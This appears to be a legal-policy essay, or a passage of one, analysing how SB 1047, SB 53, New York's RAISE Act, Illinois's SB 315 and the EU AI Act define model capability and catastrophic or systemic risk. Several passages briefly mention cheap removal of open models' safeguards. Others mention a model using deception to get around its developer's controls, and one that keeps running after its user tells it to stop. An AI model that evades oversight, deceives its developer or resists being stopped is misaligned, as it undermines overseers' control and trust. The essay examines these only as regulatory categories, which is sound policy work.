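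These readings give different results for the model that gives usable help in one conversation out of two hundred after retraining. If "reasonably" sets a degree, the model probably doesn't qualify, because 0.5 percent is a low success rate. If the word limits the circumstances, the answer depends on whether such retraining can be expected, as it can when anyone can download the model. If it describes the assessor's judgement, the answer depends on what the testers found. A sensible person who had seen the one usable answer would probably call the model capable, given the stakes. But testers who held only a hundred conversations would get no usable answer about 61 percent of the time (0.995^100), and might then reasonably conclude that the same model isn't capable.

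Little besides ordinary English usage supports the degree reading. The final text also required the developer to report the critical harms that its model "may reasonably cause", and "reasonably" can't mean "fairly well" in that phrase. A higher t would also be an odd choice for harms this severe, because even a model that helps unreliably is dangerous.

The drafting history suggests that "reasonably" describes the assessor's judgement. In February, the bill applied the word to what a developer could exclude. The version before the June committee also defined reliance on the exemption as unreasonable if the developer had overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks or reasonably foreseeable weaknesses in its tests. A weakness was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had already identified it. A company that ignored a rival's warning about a way around refusal training would therefore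 have had trouble defending its exemption. The committee deleted these provisions along with the exemption, but they show that the drafters had used "reasonably" to set a standard for the developer's assessment.

Neither committee analysis settles the meaning of the final phrase, and the earlier one, from April, predates it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the positive safety determination as essentially a finding that the model "is not capable" of being used for large-scale harms, and doesn't mention degree. It also notes that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, but says the bill may be hard to interpret because the word appears in so many of its definitions and standards. In June, the Assembly committee said that GPT-4 might be capable of causing a critical harm, but that this was unlikely. The committee evidently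 thought of capability as a fact that people could be unsure about, which again fits a reading based on the assessor's judgement better than one based on a scale of ability.

The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* repeats "reasonably capable" without explaining it. It explains two neighbouring phrases by reference to a reasonable person. "Reasonable care" is the care such a person would have taken, and an "unreasonable risk" is one such a person would not find reasonable. The summary adds that the tests had to take into account the possibility that someone could modify the model to make it more dangerous.

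This evidence supports reading "reasonably" as a description of the assessor's judgement, which in turn limits the circumstances that count. A sensible assessor would consider the modifications that people are likely to attempt and ignore fanciful ones. The word order weighs against this reading, since the drafters wrote "assess whether the covered model is reasonably capable" when they could have written "reasonably assess". But the adverb is placed just as loosely in "may reasonably cause". The legal blog Inside Global Tech gave the adverb no weight, describing the bill as addressing models "technically capable" of critical harms, which is a broader test than any of the three readings. Because the bill was vetoed, no court will decide the question.

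A standard that depends on the assessor's judgement is less protective, because it doesn't cover a dangerous model if competent people miss the danger. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, made this objection to the limited duty exemption. A developer that relied in good faith on a reasonable but mistaken conclusion would not have violated the statute, which he thought placed a lot of weight on how reasonable the companies' conclusions were. Weil proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every precaution. That would make the reading of "reasonably capable" much less important after a disaster, but regulators would still need some such phrase to decide what to require beforehand.

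### Whose changes count

A criminal can download a harmless model and retrain it into a dangerous one. The final bill partly conflated whether the danger then counts as the original model's ability with whether the original developer is responsible for it.

In the early versions, most of the duties did not apply to "derivative models", which included unmodified copies. The Assembly committee noticed that a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both their models and the derivatives. Under the final text, derivatives included unmodified copies, copies modified without fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies with limited fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new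 covered model.

By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would train a model with 500 billion parameters on another 10 trillion tokens. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of retraining measures how hard an ability was to bring out. By that measure, much of what a model learned from so much data would count as a product of the retraining, but SB 1047 could still have left the original developer answerable for it.

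The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a range. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data, whereas the bill's threshold was nearly a third of the original compute. The committee's solution was to let a state body revise the threshold from 2027 in light of new evidence.

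Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that a committed person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It concludes that a jury might find it careless to release a model with dangerous capabilities openly.

The definition of a fine-tuned derivative was ambiguous in a way that could have mattered here. It covered copies fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. If the cost is that of the threshold, every cheaper job is covered. If it is that of the actual fine-tuning, a $2.50 job is not covered, which would leave out the modification that people had most reason to worry about. Supporters assumed that cheap jobs were covered. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer remained responsible for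 any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. A court would probably have agreed, because the other reading makes little sense.

The duty to assess capability mentioned only "the covered model", but the ban on release also covered derivatives. On a strict reading, a developer could have truthfully reported that its model was not reasonably capable of critical harm and still been unable to release it, because modified copies would be too dangerous. On a broader reading, based on the words "materially enabling", the original model has arguably enabled whatever a dangerous copy does if a terrorist needs that particular model to make the copy. In thezvi's account, "materially" requires a significant contribution that made a difference to the outcome, and such a model could meet that requirement.

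The drafters also hedged on safeguards by requiring the testing procedure to take them into account "as appropriate" and to assess the risks from modifications, including removal of the safeguards. Testers could follow both instructions by giving a safeguard more credit the harder it is to remove. A filter on the company's own servers would then count for more than refusal training in a model that anyone can download and retrain.

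President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, had dealt with both matters more directly. It defined a class of powerful models partly by whether they exhibited, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that SB 1047 used the same compute threshold as the order's reporting rules. However, the bill's drafters did not copy the word "easily", which limits C by the effort a modification takes. It would cover a model whose safeguards can be removed for $2.50, but not one that needs another 10 trillion tokens of training. The February version of SB 1047 specified that experts might do the modifying, but not how much work they could put in. The final version used compute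 and cost mainly to decide who was responsible. "Easily" is vague, though courts have worked with similar terms, such as "readily converted". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Proving a negative

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that no developer could honestly say that its model was incapable of serious harm. A model that can teach students chemistry can also help a poisoner, and the more useful it is for general work, the more crimes it could assist. One example is enough to show that a model can cause harm in some circumstance, but showing that it can't would mean checking every circumstance, and users can write an unlimited number of prompts. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate committee that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones", including harms by third parties who used their models.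 Caltech researchers quoted by Brookings called the degree of confidence they thought the bill demanded "virtually impossible". Brookings agrees that developers can't be this confident, because it is hard to elicit the full capabilities of frontier models.

The final text of SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care in testing their models. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer could therefore have tested its model well, missed a dangerous ability and still complied.

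Brookings lists the claim that developers had to "prove" or "guarantee" safety as one of the main misrepresentations of the bill. It points out that when the Caltech letter appeared, the standard was "reasonable assurance", which explicitly did not require full certainty. It thinks the misunderstanding probably helped get that standard replaced with "reasonable care". It expects that this change would have meant less rigour about safety but more legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years.

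A developer that wrongly answered "no" would also have faced limited consequences. The attorney general could have sought civil penalties only if a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, involved theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings says the state could not have sued at all before harm was imminent, but the California Legislature's final text also lists injunctions (court orders to act or stop acting) without that condition.

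The exclusion of information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere partly answers the complaint about general tools, because explaining textbook chemistry did not make a model dangerous under the bill. The original definition had excluded much more, because it covered only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly committee objected that this might leave out an autonomous robot that stabbed people, since its creator could have stabbed them just as easily without it. The committee therefore limited the exclusion to information, but admitted that this solution was imperfect, partly because the information online might itself have come from another advanced AI.

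The exclusion has a gap of its own. A reader who replied to the LessWrong post *My takes on SB 1047* objected to its claim that publicly accessible information didn't count. The reader pointed out that a developer could still be liable for harm from public information that an "ordinary person" could not reasonably have got. A method in a specialist journal might be an example: any virologist could find it, but most people couldn't. This seems defensible, because putting expert knowledge within a novice's reach is one of the main ways in which a model could add to the danger. It does mean that "publicly available" was never a complete defence. (SB 53's exclusion, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarises it, does not mention an ordinary person.)

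The critics had a stronger case against the February version. To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability before it had a model to test, and certify that conclusion under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since developers could not test a model without training it and, in its view, could not train it without first making the determination. The Senate committee replied that a developer only had to determine whether it could rule the capability out. If it couldn't, as the committee expected of most developers, it could still train the model with precautions. So the Chamber was wrong that the bill would have stopped training. But the committee's reply also implied that few developers would qualify for the exemption, and two months later the Assembly committee quoted the Chamber's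 objection in explaining why it wanted to remove the exemption.

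## Capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" in California, New York and Illinois

SB 1047 dealt with a model's ability and the risk of releasing it in separate provisions, while SB 53 combines them in one phrase. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with a frontier model (its development, storage, use or deployment) "will materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does something on the Act's list, such as giving expert-level help with a biological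 weapon.

With "catastrophic risk" replaced by its definition, the full test is whether a model has capabilities that could pose a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activity will materially contribute to such a disaster. The test is easiest to understand by starting with "will", then adding "risk" and finally "could".

### Could, risk and will

The word "will" specifies the event whose chance matters, which is a disaster that actually happens and to which the developer's activity contributes. It is not a prediction that anyone will die. The model need not be the only cause. If a terrorist group uses a model to rescue a failed culture in its own laboratory, the model may have contributed materially even though the group did most of the work.

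"Risk" refers to the probability of that event, and "material" sets a minimum probability, though the Act gives no figure. "Foreseeable" excludes dangers that no sensible developer could have anticipated.

"Could" adds the circumstances. Leaving foreseeability aside, and writing H for the disaster and r for the lowest probability that is material, the phrase means:

There is a circumstance c in the set C such that P(H given M and c) ≥ r.

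This is the general template for modal phrases, with "material" standing for the threshold t. Without "could", the phrase would mean:

P(H given M and a) ≥ r,

where a is the model's actual situation, including whatever safeguards it has. Suppose that a model with its filters on has a one-in-10-million chance each year of contributing to a disaster, and that without them the chance is one in 1,000. Suppose also that any chance above one in 100,000 is material. The model as sold does not pose a catastrophic risk. It does have capabilities that could pose one, provided that circumstances without filters count.

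The order of the Act's requirements suggests that capabilities count even if safeguards block their use. The framework must first cover assessing capabilities against thresholds, then mitigations "based on the results" of those assessments, and then a review of whether the mitigations are adequate. If a developer could count its filters at the first step, good filters would keep the model below the threshold, and the framework would then require no filters. Assessing capabilities before counting safeguards avoids this circularity.

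The Act also gives some guidance on whether disasters caused by outsiders' retraining count. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that releases a model for download has therefore deployed it for modification, and that deployment may have materially contributed to a disaster caused by a retrained copy. The word "storage" similarly suggests that disasters involving stolen models count. In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked the legislature to state that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated party substantially modifies its model, but the Act as signed contains no such statement. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, reprints their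 letter.

Courts generally try to give each word in a statute some effect, and treating "could" as padding would bring back the circularity. That weaker reading is still possible, because people often say that something "could pose a risk" when they mean only that it poses one. One of the Act's findings also refers to capabilities that "could pose potential catastrophic risk", where "potential" adds nothing obvious.

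"Could" might also express doubt about the evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in 200 chance that an untested model would raise the yearly probability of disaster to one in 1,000, and otherwise expects no danger. Its overall estimate is one in 200,000, which is below the assumed minimum. On this epistemic reading, the model still has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, because it might pose a material risk. This reading fits the wording less well, because the wording concerns what the model "has", and "foreseeable" already covers what the developer can know.

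### What finding (j) says about "could have"

The Act opens with findings, which explain the legislature's reasons but impose no duties. Finding (j) records a concern that advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" unless companies develop them with care. The operative provision, section 22757.12(a)(2), has "could" in a different place. Let Hx mean that the model has capability x, and Px that x poses a catastrophic risk. The symbol ◇ means "in at least one circumstance that counts", and ∃x means "there is a capability x such that":

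Finding (j): ◇∃x (Hx ∧ Px)

Section 22757.12(a)(2): ∃x (Hx ∧ ◇Px)

In the finding, "could" applies to both the capability and the risk, so both may be merely possible. In the operative provision, it applies only to the risk, so the model must already have the capability.

If further training counts as a circumstance, a model that has used more than 10^26 operations but is still in training could satisfy the finding's formula but not the operative one. Suppose the model writes good essays but knows no virology, and nothing it can do now would pose a catastrophic risk in any circumstance. Two more months of training on biology papers would give it a new ability that does pose such a risk.

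The reverse can't happen if the same circumstances count in both formulas, because a capability can pose a risk only in circumstances where the model has it.

Developers sometimes give warnings that fit the finding. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 16 hearing, quotes Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that year. Google reported that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, because revisions in the next few months might produce a model that reached Google's critical level. OpenAI, in a document the committee also quotes, described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Neither company claimed that its current model had the capability. The Act allows "multiple-tiered thresholds", which leaves room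 for early warnings, but its narrow-scope wording doesn't require them.

The contrast is too slight to decide a lawsuit by itself, and a court would start from the operative text. In the July draft, the corresponding finding cited "growing evidence" that advanced systems "could pose catastrophic risks", with no mention of capabilities. The later version weakened the evidence to a "concern" and moved "could", and neither committee analysis explains why. The finding about "potential catastrophic risk" has the same word order as the operative provision, so the drafters may just have been varying their phrasing.

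### From a dangerous capability to a model "doing" something

Under California's SB 53 as signed, the disaster must arise from an incident "involving a frontier model doing" a listed act. Under the July 2025 draft, it had to involve a "dangerous capability", defined as "the capacity of a foundation model to do" any of several things. The Assembly committee added to this wording in July, and the legislature amended the bill again on September 2 and 5, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

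| Subject | Draft with the July amendments | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| The incident must involve | A "dangerous capability" | A frontier model "doing" a listed act |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting in one | Carrying one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Thresholds show whether a model | "has attained a dangerous capability or poses a catastrophic risk" | "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" |
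| Reaching a threshold for the first time | A reportable incident | Not an incident in itself |
| Level of detail | "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject |

Under the new definition, a disaster counts only if a model actually did something on the list. But the thresholds still concern ability, because a developer has to determine what its model's capabilities could lead to, and it can do so before the model has harmed anyone. The committee evidently thought the bill was still about ability, since its September analysis describes the change as "collapsing" the definition of dangerous capabilities into that of catastrophic risk but still calls each of the listed acts "a capability".

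The required scale of harm changed more. Under the July wording, a model reached a dangerous capability if it could assist in a cyberattack of any size. Because the draft joined capability and risk with "or", a model that could help a teenager break into a school's website arguably qualified even if it posed no risk of a disaster. The signed Act covers only capabilities that could pose a risk of harm on the statutory scale.

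The Act also treats human-led hacking differently. Suppose a criminal supervises every step of an attack that does $2 billion of damage, and a model writes the code. In July, the model's ability to assist was enough to meet the definition. The signed Act counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so it excludes this one. Google's critical level for cyberattacks, as quoted in the July analysis, covers a model that "can be used to significantly assist" with them, which would include the criminal's model. A company that ignored such a threshold might argue that the Act doesn't enforce it, because the Act defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

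In one of the July amendments, the drafters distinguished what a model is able to do from the risk it actually poses. The bill had let a developer explain which models it excluded from its safety protocol because they "do not pose" material catastrophic risks. The committee changed this to models that are "incapable of posing" such risks, which would have stopped a developer from excluding a dangerous model because it had excellent filters. The signed Act has no equivalent provision, so the amendment only indirectly supports the broad reading of "could pose". But it suggests that the committee would have rejected an argument that good filters make a model incapable of posing these risks.

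### Summaries that replace "will" with "could"

Several widely available summaries change the California Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a risk that a developer's use of a model "could cause" the deaths, injuries or damage, where the Act has "will materially contribute". The policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also refers to a risk that a model "could" do certain things.

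This makes the definition much broader and brings back a problem that SB 1047 had while its ban on release used the word "can". Once testers have got dangerous help from a model without its filters, no safeguard can reduce the risk that the model "could" cause harm. SB 53 does use "could", but before "risk", where it affects only the provision on thresholds. In the definition, "could" would also affect every other duty that refers to catastrophic risk.

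The Future of Privacy Forum makes a second change by listing mass harm, help with weapons, autonomous crime and evasion of control as alternatives joined by "or". Under that version, a model that kept running a harmless program after its user told it to stop would meet the definition. The Act counts evasion only if it leads to a disaster on the statutory scale. The organisation's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), published after New York passed its own law, begins the definition in the Act's own words.

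Errors also occur in the other direction. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* defines the risk as one that a model's development or use "will result in" the harm. That is stricter than the Act, because the terrorist group with its own laboratory might have succeeded eventually without the model, so one could doubt that the deaths resulted from it. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill described "risks that could foreseeably and materially contribute" to mass casualties, which applies foreseeability and materiality to the contribution rather than the risk. In *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a summary for the news site CalMatters, Johnson wrote that the bill required companies to test models for their "ability" to enable attacks. The signed Act requires a large developer to describe its approach to such tests and to follow it.

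These summaries have no legal force. A company would probably do more than the law requires if it relied on Goodwin's version, and might do less if it relied on the newsletter's.

### New York's route to California's definition

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). The rule concerned the risk from an actual deployment, so a developer could take its safeguards into account when assessing that risk.

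The bill limited a developer's responsibility for harm by another person. According to the text that the New York State Senate published, such harm resulted from the developer's activities only if they were "a substantial factor" in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as "a probable consequence" of them, and the harm "could have been" reasonably prevented. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an online commentary on the bill, reproduces the last condition, but the Future of Privacy Forum reverses it to harm that "could *not* have been" reasonably prevented. The Forum's summary also presents "probable consequence" as a condition on harm in general. In the bill, it applied only where another person had intervened, so a disaster caused by a model acting alone did not have to meet it.

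The phrase "probable consequence" would have been ambiguous in scope. Suppose a model has 10 million users, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack with it. The chance that at least one of them tries is above 99.99 percent, so an attack by someone is a probable consequence of deployment. That is the de dicto reading. On the de re reading, the question is whether the particular attacker's conduct was probable. It was extremely improbable, and a developer would have argued this in court. California's definition mostly avoids the problem because it refers to the risk that the deployment as a whole will contribute to a disaster, whoever carries it out.

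After the bill passed, the governor and the legislature negotiated changes that removed the bar on deployment, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the law. The 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the whole article that the 2025 act had created. Much of the new text follows California's, though it keeps several provisions from the original, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The new definition of catastrophic risk, set out in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), includes California's phrase "will materially contribute".

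New York's amendment replaced a test that few models would have failed with a phrase that covers more models, but it also weakened the duty on developers. The 2025 version barred them from selling a model that posed an unreasonable risk, while the amended version lets them sell a model whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk if they follow their own frameworks. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

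### Illinois and the role of auditors

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same "could pose" phrase as California's act. "Could" has narrow scope in both, so the model must already have the capability. The main difference is that SB 315 requires a yearly outside audit.

The July amendments to California's bill would also have required yearly audits from 2030. The auditor would have had to report on compliance and identify any part of the safety protocol too unclear for anyone to tell whether the developer had complied. A developer that promised to act on "severe" capabilities without defining them might have had to explain itself every year. The legislature removed the audit requirement in September. In July, the committee had acknowledged doubts about whether enough qualified auditors existed. People had raised the same doubts about other bills, including AB 1405, a California measure on AI auditing.

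An auditor who checks only compliance can do little about a badly chosen threshold. A developer's framework might call for action when a model helps novices in ordinary use. If the model doesn't do so but is dangerous without its safeguards, the auditor may still find that the developer complied fully.

### Thresholds set by the developer

SB 53 leaves each developer to set its own thresholds, and the idea of using thresholds came from the companies. In July, the committee observed that Google and OpenAI already used them to report their models' progress. It added thresholds to the bill partly so that outside experts could test a model against them and check the developer's claims. Experts can do this only if the developer states its thresholds precisely enough for someone else to apply them.

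The example thresholds that the committee quotes from Google and OpenAI both describe what a person can do with a model, and neither includes a probability of disaster. A developer with such a threshold treats the ability as the warning sign and considers whether the risk is material later, when it chooses safeguards. This fits the broad reading of "could pose". It also means the developer doesn't have to estimate how many people will attempt a biological attack, which is difficult.

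Suppose that two developers own identical models. One tests for help with biological weapons using expert prompting and no safeguards, and the other tests the product as customers use it. Only the first developer's model crosses its threshold, so only that developer must apply the safeguards promised in its framework. Both frameworks are adequate on a strict reading of "could", limited to ordinary use, but on the broad reading the second developer has set a threshold for the wrong thing. California's attorney general might then seek a penalty against the second developer for failing to publish a compliant framework. The case would be hard to win, because the Act requires developers only to describe how they approach the subject.

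Most of the other duties refer to catastrophic risk without "could", so they depend on the model's actual situation. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a similar duty in New York. A company's researchers may use a model without the filters that customers have, so a capability that poses no catastrophic risk in the product may pose one inside the company. Missing safeguards may therefore count when a developer assesses internal use, as they do where the law uses "could". California's July draft would have required developers to publish the assessments, but the signed Act keeps the summaries confidential.

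Incident reports depend even less on what a model could do. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the signed Act require actual harm. The theft of a model's parameters, even if the model has crossed its developer's highest threshold, is reportable as unauthorised access only if it results in death or bodily injury. The July draft made the theft itself reportable. The fourth kind covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, so a developer can discover the ability in testing without having an incident to report.

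Whistleblower protection also requires more than a possible risk. An employee who assesses or manages such dangers is protected when reporting that the developer's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. But an engineer may not qualify on this ground if she finds that a model would be dangerous if its filters failed, yet thinks the filters are good. She would have a better claim if the company had also ignored its own framework, because the Act separately protects reports of violations.

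The ban on materially false or misleading statements applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a framework. It covers statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models and about how the developer manages that risk. Suppose a company announces that its model "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" after testers removed the safeguards and got such help from it. One of the two engineers would call the statement true because the product has safeguards, while the other would call it false because the model can give that help without them. The company could have avoided the dispute by adding "with its safeguards in place". In its defence, it could rely on the exception, which the legislature added after July, for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The ambiguity of "can" would help that defence, though less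 so if the company's own framework defined the capability by tests without safeguards.

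## "High-impact capabilities" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act starts by comparing a model with other models, whereas the American state laws address what a model's capabilities could lead to. Under Article 3(64), in the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The definition names no harm and contains no "can", "could" or other modal word, although the term sounds like a prediction. A model could meet the definition by matching the most advanced models at mathematics, law and programming, even if nobody could identify a way to cause harm with it.

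The general template for modal phrases doesn't fit Article 3(64), because the definition is a comparison between models and involves no harm whose probability a tester could estimate. To apply it, a regulator has to know which models to compare with, as of what date, and how to measure them.

The Act links high-impact capabilities to harm through the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on the model. The impact may come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, public security, safety, public health or society in general.

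The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader than California's definition of "catastrophic risk" because it sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. A model that led thousands of employers to reject applicants unfairly might present a systemic risk in Europe but would not present a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Read literally, the definition's wording about reach doesn't require a negative effect.

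"Reasonably foreseeable" does not specify which circumstances count. An effect may be foreseeable once someone has removed a model's safeguards but not while they are in place. The EU's legislators were more specific when they amended the Act in 2026 to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban covers systems intended for that purpose, and also systems that lack adequate safeguards if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification". "Reproducible" excludes a one-off result, and "without significant technical modification" excludes heavy retraining. Article 3(65) has no such limits. A lawyer could argue that the legislators knew how to exclude modified systems and chose not to for systemic risk,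 though the two provisions are two years apart and deal with different problems.

### Two readings of "the most advanced"

"The most advanced models" can be read de re or de dicto, like "a woman" in the sentence about President Carter's court appointment. It can mean the particular models that were leading when the EU adopted the Act in June 2024 (de re) or whichever models are leading on the day of the assessment (de dicto).

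Suppose a single test measures general ability, and a model is among the most advanced if it scores within 10 points of the highest-scoring model. Six hypothetical models are released over three years.

| Year | New models and scores | High-impact, de re (40 or more) | High-impact, de dicto (within 10 points of the current best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Alder 50, Birch 44 | Alder, Birch | Alder, Birch |
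| 2025 | Cedar 62, Dogwood 47 | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | Cedar |
| 2026 | Elm 75, Fir 58 | All six | Elm |

On the de re reading, the threshold stays at 40, so the class can only grow. On the de dicto reading, the threshold rises from 40 to 52 and then to 65, so Alder and Birch leave the class in 2025 and Cedar leaves in 2026. Fir never qualifies on this reading, although it scores higher than Alder did when Alder was the best model.

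The best argument for the de re reading is that Alder did not become safer when Cedar overtook it. If Alder could help someone make a pathogen in 2024, it still can. The argument against that reading is that defenders have had two years to get used to what Alder can do, while nobody yet knows much about Elm. A regulator with a small staff might reasonably want to spend its time on Elm.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which studies a different part of the rules, lists the usual methods for interpreting EU texts: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose. Ordinary meaning slightly favours the de dicto reading, because "the most advanced" with no date usually means the most advanced now. The surrounding law favours it more clearly. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when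 necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", which would make little sense if the standard had been frozen in 2024. The purpose could support either reading.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt the de dicto reading. They say that the definition does not refer to a fixed level and that the required level is expected to change over time "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". But the test is whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", when the developer reports it to the Commission. If the rules had applied throughout the invented timeline, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm would each have qualified when they appeared, and none would have an obvious way to leave the class later. The class would still only grow, but by 2026 it would have four members instead of six.

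Article 51 classifies a model if it "has" high-impact capabilities, so the developer of a model that newer ones have surpassed could argue that its model no longer has them. No court has ruled on this argument.

### What "recorded" adds

"Recorded" suggests results that somebody has measured, rather than abilities a model may have without anyone knowing. Grammatically, the word applies only to the leading models that set the standard, while the model under assessment has to "have" capabilities that match theirs.

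Poor elicitation therefore has opposite effects depending on which model is being tested. Suppose the leading model can solve 80 percent of a set of problems, but its testers use a bad prompt and record 60 percent. A rival that solves 65 percent now exceeds the highest recorded score, so the testers' mistake has brought it under the law. If the rival's own testers are careless and record only 55 percent, its developer has evidence that the model falls short, even though it can solve enough problems to qualify. The standard will probably come from good tests, because companies like to publish high scores for their best models, but a developer whose model is near the threshold has more reason to test badly.

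The two engineers' dispute about safeguards hardly arises here, because a model's general test scores will be much the same with its safeguards on or off. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons still answers questions about algebra.

In its guidelines, the Commission asks for a model's "actual or forecasted benchmark results". These can include forecasts based on scaling analyses, which use the performance trend in smaller models to estimate how a large one will perform. The Commission has to accept forecasts because a developer may have to notify it before the model exists.

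### From threshold to classification

Classification usually starts with the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines expect providers to estimate the total compute before the main training run, because they have to plan and allocate computing resources in advance. A provider may therefore have to report a model before training has given it any capabilities. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider reached it.

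Compute used after the main training run also counts, because the European Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of one model's life. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and later added 2 × 10^24 would cross the threshold. Harding and Sharadin, by contrast, regard a retrained model as a different model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an outsider who retrains a model takes on a provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute, or more than 2 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 6 × 10^25. SB 1047 instead had one fixed figure for every model.

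A model below the threshold can come under the rules if the Commission designates it. Annex XIII, which the consultancy Springflod's *Annex XIII* page reproduces, lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- the compute used for training
- the types of input and output
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to
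- its impact on the EU market through its reach
- the number of registered end-users

The list's example of a specific input or output, "biological sequences", is the closest it comes to naming a harm. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact through its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption isn't decisive, because Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an overall assessment. Still, a mediocre model might qualify as posing systemic risk because it is popular. This fits badly with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The drafters seem to have treated reach as an alternative to capability without adjusting the definition.

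A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model from six months after the Commission designates it, if there are new reasons to do so. Article 52 does not give this right to a provider whose model qualified through its own capabilities. A model that newer ones have surpassed may therefore be easier to remove from the list if it was designated by the Commission.

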